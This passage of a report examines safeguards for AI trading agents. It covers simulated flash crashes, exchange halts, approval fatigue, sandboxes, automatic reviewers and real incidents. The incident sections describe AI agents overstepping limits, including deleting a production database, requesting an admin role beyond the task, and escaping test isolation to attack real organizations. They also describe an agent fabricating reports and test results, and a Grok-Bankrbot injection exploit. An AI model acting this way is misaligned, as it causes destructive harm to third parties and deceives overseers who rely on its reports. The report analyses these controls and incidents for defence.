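The hard limits work less well against the headline because a loss halt acts only after a loss. The first agents to read the headline sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of runs still end in a flash crash. In the outside crash, the falling price triggers the halts before the agents' own sales can deepen the fall.

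A third control makes agents ignore a headline until a second source confirms it. The headline had no effect when this control worked. But if it failed for a random half of 400 agents, for instance because another outlet had copied the story, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

### Selling at a loss or halting

A stop-loss and a loss halt can have the same trigger but opposite effects on the market. Wang and Saxena replaced the loss halt with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold and ran each of the three shocks 50 times with each of the three models. In 400 of these 450 runs, the price fell by more than half.

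Under the price rule, value traders buy 240 shares a second at $97, which is less than one agent's holding. If ten stop-losses trigger in the same second, the agents sell 3,000 shares, and the price drops by at least another $1.10. That drop pushes more agents past their thresholds, and their sales lower the price again. A loss halt at the same 3% loss removes a potential seller instead, which gives value traders time to catch up.

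The fast halt did not solve this problem, because stop-loss orders bypass it in the simulation. Even with the halt on, the outside crash became a collapse in all 150 runs. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey published in May, had already listed simultaneous stop-losses as a plausible risk, but noted a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on a market.

For a single account, a stop-loss may still be a good idea. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6,400 positions that agents had opened and closed on a cryptocurrency platform run by the researchers' own company. A fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points over the agents' own exits. Most of the trades used simulated money, and the agents' orders did not move the price, so a cascade could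 not have appeared in this comparison. Each customer may therefore gain from a stop-loss even though everyone loses if hundreds of agents trading one small stock use the same one.

The simulation is also biased toward halting, because the stock is always worth $100 and value traders always return. Wang and Saxena therefore tested a case in which the stock's true value drops by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their customers ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who just held their shares. With both controls, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. This result is reassuring for a single drop within an hour, but not for a company that loses value over several weeks. A halted agent would keep those shares until the customer stepped in, so a loss halt needs to alert the customer.

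### The 2010 flash crash and exchange pauses

Exchanges have halts of their own, and one of them helped end the flash crash of May 6, 2010. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator (the CFTC), describes a market already nervous about economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers had trouble finding buyers. One firm then used a trading program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion.

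The official inquiry was the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Nearly $1 trillion in market value disappeared within minutes that day. According to FOW's trade-press article *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the firm's program kept selling until 2:51.

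American exchanges now apply a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down to individual stocks. In the version that Wang and Saxena simulated, the price must stay within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. They simulated the fake headline 300 times under this rule, with 200 or 400 agents and each of the three models, and trading never paused.

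This is because the average falls along with the price. Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then about $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is about $91.96, so a fall of 8% stays just inside it. In the runs with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2%.

The pause did begin in the outside crash, about twice per run, and it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still deeper than the 9.2% fall without agents. The agents' orders wait during a pause and reach the market afterwards. The fast halt reacts earlier because it compares the fall over the last minute with a threshold that does not move with the price.

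An early trigger also stops harmless trading. In this market, three standard deviations come to less than 25 cents, about the effect of two agents selling at once. In an hour with no shock, the fast halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times, for a total of about six minutes. It stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, for a total of about 24 minutes, because they buy after small falls, which moves the price more often.

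A threshold of five standard deviations reduced false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. Combined with the hard limits, it still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents. False halts might be more common in real markets, where large price moves occur more often than in the simulation's random noise. A ten-minute delay would hardly matter to a long-term saver, but it might make an agent that trades on short dips useless.

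### Why account limits do not limit the total

Limits on individual accounts don't cap how much the agents can sell in total. In the simulation, 400 agents can sell 400 × 300 = 120,000 shares without any of them breaking its limit. A cap on order size has the same weakness. Wang and Saxena had each agent split its sale into four equal orders over one decision cycle, much as a cap of 75 shares per order would force it to. The headline then never caused a flash crash with 200 agents, but always caused one with 400.

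This would matter less if the agents' mistakes were independent, because one agent's mistaken sale would often meet another's mistaken purchase. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe how far such canceling can go. They split each agent's action into a response to mispricing and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

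(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of agents, N, grows, the term containing N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many were used, so adding agents could remove only about half of it.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this is right, spreading customers over several AI providers helps less than one might expect. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the 21 pairs analyzed come from only seven models and so overlap heavily.

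Ross and colleagues also simulated a market, and found that it is not always harmful for agents to act alike. As language models replaced traders who acted at random, the price followed the stock's true value more closely. The effect reversed when every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The pricing error with only language models trading was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Constant, unanimous misinformation is an extreme test, but the result is consistent with FARSIGHT's conclusion that the main danger is a false belief shared by many agents.

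The fast halt works on many agents at once because its trigger, the market price, is the same for all of them. A broker could also add up the orders from all its customers' agents in each stock and slow them down when too many are buying or too many are selling. No customer can do this, because only the broker sees the total. The drawback is that one customer's order would wait because of what other customers' agents were doing.

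### Timing, order size and market depth

Wang and Saxena repeated the experiment with different assumptions. The table shows how often the fake headline caused a flash crash without controls. The agents trade like DeepSeek except in the mixed group.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| The headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
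| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Five kinds of investor, such as savers and day traders | 4% | 100% |
| All three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Each agent decides at its own interval of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

Timing makes the biggest difference. When agents decide at different intervals, their sales spread out and value traders can absorb more of the selling, although 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Real agents run on different schedules, so the main result probably understates how many agents a crash would take. Agents that decide every 60 seconds sell into a fall sooner, and they deepened the outside crash to 35.9%.

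The whole-position sales come from a simple test in which a model managed one holding and read one alarming report about it. An agent with a varied portfolio might sell less. Wang and Saxena also tried other bad news and a prompt in which analysts and a risk manager advise the trader, and DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases each time. They then had Luna make live decisions in the simulated market, so it reacted to prices its own agents had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, as it had with the probabilities measured earlier.

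The number of agents needed to crash the price also grows with market depth. The main simulation describes a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, or $45 million for all 1,500, and many real accounts may hold far less. Such a crash seems much more plausible in a small stock that is popular with agents than in the stock of one of the largest companies.

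### Do real agents act this much alike?

In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each to trade at live prices for seven days in October 2026. Each agent used one of four models. Some agents worked alone, while others could read messages or notes from nine others using the same model.

All 50 agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chip maker TSM, including those that worked alone, and 46 bought them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. They had the same instructions and tools, so the model alone may not explain the similarity. Communication made agents in some groups more similar. On a given morning, two agents in a communicating group placed an order for the same stock in the same direction 21% of the time, compared with 11% for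 isolated agents. Agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol kept an average of 82% of their money in an index fund. The study shows that agents can crowd into one stock, but not what happens when they all sell, because simulated orders do not move prices.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes contrary evidence from a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a classic test of herding with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They began to copy the crowd when they were told to maximize profit and copying was profitable. But this test measures whether agents imitate one another, and the agents in FARSIGHT's headline runs can sell together without doing so, because they all react to the same report.

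In early 2026, Barton and colleagues' company ran 3,505 customer accounts that traded 12 speculative cryptocurrency tokens with real money for 21 days. The agents all used the same model, and each made a decision about every five minutes, close to the interval in FARSIGHT. On one day, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour, at a peak of 441 purchases a minute. The 400 simulated agents place about 100 orders a minute, so real agents can act at least as closely together as the simulated ones.

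Their selling was less uniform. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, but 93% of all trades took place in five-minute periods with both buyers and sellers. In one wave of 438 sales, the typical gap between two sales was 9.5 seconds, compared with an average of 0.6 seconds for 400 agents in the simulation. The slower pace gives buyers more time to respond and an automatic halt more time to take effect.

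## Usage records, surveys and incident reports

Researchers who run a benchmark or a simulated market choose the attack and count every outcome. Nobody counts outcomes this carefully when agents are in ordinary use. The evidence from deployment is mostly banks' statements to reporters, companies' surveys and product data, and accounts published after something goes wrong.

### How banks restrict agents

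All the major US banks use agents, in areas such as wealth management and payments. In November 2026 Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized banks had tightened the controls on agents they built themselves. They did so after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into other companies' systems, according to the text of the report in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several set up teams to check whether their own systems had the same weaknesses. Most of the details come from unnamed sources. The table shows how many of these sources described each measure.

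| Measure | Type of control | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents from critical systems | Isolation | Four |
| Give agents fewer credentials and restrict which systems and activities they cover | Roles and permissions | Two |
| Manage agents in the bank's existing identity and access programs | Roles and permissions | Two |
| Limit how long an agent can keep working | Limit on amount | One |
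| Limit how much work an agent can do | Limit on amount | One |
| Keep passwords, activity records and security controls out of agents' reach | Protection of credentials and logs | Three |
| Build kill switches that disconnect a faulty agent (under review) | Emergency stop | Four |

Reuters had only one source for some of these measures and did not link any of them to a named bank. Its report also does not assess how well the measures work. Still, the list suggests that banks are mostly extending controls they already had for employees and software. One source said banks now treat agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's login.

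Stopping an agent can cause problems if the bank depends on it. One source said banks are therefore testing backup procedures for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

In June 2025, BNY was using one kind of AI agent to find weaknesses in its software and write fixes for a human manager to approve, and another to check payment instructions. Neither kind had broad access to company information, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. Peter Chapman, chief technology officer of Grasshopper Bank, told American Banker that his bank was paying attention to which data, privileges and environments its models can access, and to keeping clear records of what they do.

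Banks are stricter with outside agents that customers bring in. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and the broker Charles Schwab block these agents, often after customers have given the agents their passwords. Citigroup also stops them from logging in, but allows read-only access through approved services. Schwab is building a connection that would let outside agents look up balances and do research, but not move money.

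Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. This is one of the few published counts of how often a control blocks agents, but it excludes any agents that Schwab mistook for customers.

### Surveys of kill switches and credentials

Surveys could show how common such controls are, but the main figures come from companies that sell related products. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). Asked in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared, about 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols, which cover how to shut down a model.

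American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds the two shares together, and its headline overstates the result. Respondents named their bank's weakest area, and 79 of 230 (34%) named kill-switch protocols. A well-prepared bank also has a weakest area, and a bank with no kill switch might be even worse at something else, so the survey doesn't show how many banks have a working switch. Several respondents may also work at the same bank. Wolters Kluwer (2026) encouraged the headline's misreading in its own announcement, which describes the 34% of respondents as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

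A bank may have a kill switch and still be unable to use it well. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control. A bank also has to decide who may use the switch, what should trigger it and what will replace the agent. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that most institutions have not defined abnormal behavior, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done. Meghji recommends first slowing the agent down, then restricting what it can do, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it completely.

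AI Check In's *Leading Banks Hire Customer-Facing AI Agents* cites a 2025 study by SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities and permissions. The study found that 23% of firms had agents that someone had manipulated into revealing credentials, and 80% had observed unintended actions. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because an unintended action could be anything from a misfiled document to a wrong payment. The 23% figure is more specific, and it is consistent with NVIDIA's report that its testers persuaded agents to reveal keys in the chat. But SailPoint benefits if firms worry about this problem, and neither figure shows how common it is among all agents.

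### How people respond to approval requests

Many agents ask a person before they take a risky action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That isn't alarming in itself, because most of the requests are probably for safe commands. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but we would also expect this difference if people read plans and approve commands without reading them.

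Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, hired by a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

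The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than an engineer with a live database. However, low stakes do not easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start. For a trading agent, this suggests that asking the customer to approve every order is a poor safeguard if nearly all orders are small and routine, because by the fiftieth request the customer may approve a $10,000 order as readily as a $100 one.

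Users can also turn off the permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a request. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which permits almost everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

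### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox reduces permission requests because the agent has to ask only when it needs something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in the company's own use. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, stop 40% less often than others. By February 2026, a third of requests on the platforms that supported Cursor's sandbox ran inside it. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. They call the snapshot illustrative and note that the ratio depends on the task and the setup.

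These figures can't be used to rank the sandboxes, because Anthropic counted requests, Cursor counted stops and OpenAI counted actions. They also measure convenience more than safety, because none of the companies counted the harmful actions its sandbox prevented. Sandboxes may plausibly also improve safety indirectly by reducing the number of requests people see. An 84% reduction leaves 16 requests out of 100, and the tester study suggests that people are more likely to notice a dangerous command among fewer requests.

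Sandboxing would not reduce requests to approve trades, because every order has to leave the sandbox to reach the broker. A trading limit can reduce them by letting orders below a set amount go through automatically, under a rolling cap on their total, so that the customer has to review only the large ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI now also use automatic reviewers, which are models that allow or block risky actions. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. After Anthropic improved it, the reviewer missed 7% of synthetic attacks in a separate test by the AI safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and in 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But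 the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and a model graded the harm, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it used them to justify making the reviewer the default. Even so, an automated reviewer that doesn't tire is probably better than a person who approves nearly everything, though it does not replace a fixed limit. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

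### Permissions wider than the task

An agent with too many permissions can do serious damage without any attacker. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), Replit's AI agent, which customers use to build software, reportedly deleted the live production database of a company called SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent also produced records of 4,000 people who did not exist, fabricated reports and falsified test results. ABA Banking Journal describes this as an attempt to cover its tracks, but the false output alone is not enough to determine why the agent produced it.

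The agent could still change the live database during the freeze. A role with read-only access to that database would have prevented the deletion, regardless of how the model interpreted the freeze, and developers could still have let the agent work on a separate copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing an automatic separation between development and production databases.

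Personal agents can also have more permissions than they need. American Banker mentions a 2026 case in which an agent running on OpenClaw deleted a Meta executive's inbox. An agent that sorts email needs to read and label messages, but it rarely needs permission to delete them permanently.

Anthropic describes another case from 2026, in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude instead tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked the action because the role didn't match the request.

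If the agent's role had not included the right to assign administrator roles, the cloud service would also have refused the request, and the outcome would have depended less on the reviewer's judgment. In RBAC, an agent that can edit the user assignment can give itself or others any role in the system. Anthropic is the only source for this case, which it published in an announcement promoting the reviewer.

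### No limit on the amount

In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet and social media account, mistakenly gave away tokens worth about $450,000. Its owner, pashpashpash, describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The owner had put $50,000 in the wallet and let the agent trade and spend freely. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, or about 52 million tokens. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sent them to people who asked for money online.

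A software error made the agent's session unusable, and the owner had to start a new one. The agent read records of its earlier conversations and resumed its habit, but it had lost track of the gift from the token's creators. When a stranger asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for that purchase and sent all 52 million tokens, worth about 1,500 times as much as intended.

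The owner first suspected a prompt injection but found no sign of one. A sandbox or a role check would not have helped, because the owner wanted the agent to send tokens to strangers. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped this one, but pashpashpash describes no such cap. According to the post, the crash and the gap in the agent's memory caused the loss. Fixing the memory would prevent this mistake, but a cap would also limit the damage from unforeseen ones.

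The case also shows that a dedicated account limits losses to the amount deposited only if the balance can't grow without the owner's involvement. The owner put in $50,000, but the strangers' gift and the rising token price made the wallet worth many times more. The cap therefore has to cover everything that leaves the wallet, including assets the owner never put there.

No company disputes this account, and pashpashpash admits to an oversight. But most of the details come from the owner, whose agent earned trading fees from the resulting publicity. The $450,000 figure is an estimate based on the market price. Selling so many tokens at once would have lowered that price, so the recipient probably could not have sold them for that much.

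### Borrowed authority

In May 2026, attackers exploited the connection between Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. Grok had a wallet that Bankrbot could operate. On May 4, a user of the social network X reportedly got Grok to post a message that Bankrbot accepted as an order. Bankrbot then transferred 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $200,000 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*.

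This was a confused deputy problem, with a second bot between the attacker and the deputy. Grok's public text could be a translation, a joke or a quotation, so it should not have counted as permission to spend money. Another weakness, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, was that the attacker could apparently widen the wallet's transfer privileges from outside by sending it a membership token. The original message was no longer available when CryptoSlate examined the case, so this reconstruction is partly uncertain.

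A better design would have accepted orders only through a channel that identifies the wallet's owner, and allowed only the owner or an administrator to change the wallet's permissions. A cap on transfers or an allowlist of recipients would have reduced the loss even if Bankrbot had misread the message.

On May 19, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. It temporarily locked down the system and promised to reimburse all losses, which is more than Coinbase or Robinhood commits to in its terms for agents. The Bankr post quoted in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* does not give a cause. Yu Xian, who founded the security firm SlowMist, believes the attacker again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. Yu linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker, but that total isn't necessarily the amount stolen.

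Accounts also differ on how much of the money from May 4 was returned. According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, the attacker returned 80% of it, whereas MEXC reports that the wallet got all of it back. Neither is a first-hand account. Even a full refund would be little evidence of how well the controls worked, because it depended on the attacker's cooperation after the transfer.

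### Missing and broken isolation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. The tests asked the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the environments as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company.

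The harm varied between cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and it used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

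The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but no working control enforced this. The claim may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The most direct remedy would have been to block the network and test every possible route out before the exercise. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it lists live monitoring and closer review of the logs among the measures that could have helped. The company had deliberately run the models without the safeguards against hacking that it uses in its products.

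Anthropic was slow to discover the incidents. It found the first three, which dated back as far as April, only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. That review missed a fourth incident from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. The two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

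Anthropic published the incidents itself, so the facts are not in dispute, but its interpretation has changed. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had read the evidence in ways that favored continuing the task. When it reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

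Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. Claude Code's automatic reviewer would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's explanation can repeat the model's mistake, while a network block doesn't depend on either one's assessment.

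But the network can't be blocked when a task requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. An allowlist of permitted destinations would have been more useful in that test.

In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the models themselves broke the isolation during a test with reduced safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not find evidence of its models' involvement until July 20. OpenAI accepts responsibility and acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Stronger isolation might have prevented the breakout, and better monitoring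 could have shortened it.

Both companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office or trading agent would behave this way. They are better evidence about isolation and monitoring, since two leading AI companies took days or months to notice that their test environments were no longer contained.

### How often the controls worked

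People write incident reports about failures, so the reports don't show how often controls succeed. Suppose four agents cause large losses in a year because their order caps fail. The four reports would be the same whether eight agents tried to exceed their caps and the caps failed half the time, or 4,000 tried and the caps failed once in a thousand attempts.

Dividing incident counts by the number of agents or sessions does not give the failure rate of the isolation. The three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 0.004%. In the other runs, some models may have had an open connection and never used it, and others may never have tested a connection that was properly closed. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of attempts to get out and the number that the isolation stopped.

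The known cases are also unrepresentative. Lobstar Wilde and Grok operated in public, where anyone could see the transfers. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and found another when it searched again. A bank whose agent made a costly mistake in a private system might correct it, compensate the customer and never publish anything. Known cases may therefore be most common where people look hardest or losses are easiest to see, rather than where controls are weakest.

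Claims about which control would have helped are similarly limited. A working $1,000 cap would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer, but the case doesn't show how often it would also have blocked large transfers the owner wanted. With controls that depend on human judgment, such as manual approval, even the benefit is uncertain, because the owner might have approved the transfer.

Companies could fill some of these gaps from records they already keep. A broker could publish how many orders its caps checked, how many they refused, and how many mistakes it found in a random sample of each. It could also regularly submit harmless test orders above the cap and count how many get through. Current figures are less complete. For example, Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May included at least one refusal by the automatic reviewer. Anthropic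 calls this evidence that the reviewer has a real effect, but the figure does not show how many of those refusals stopped something harmful, or how many harmful actions the reviewer allowed.
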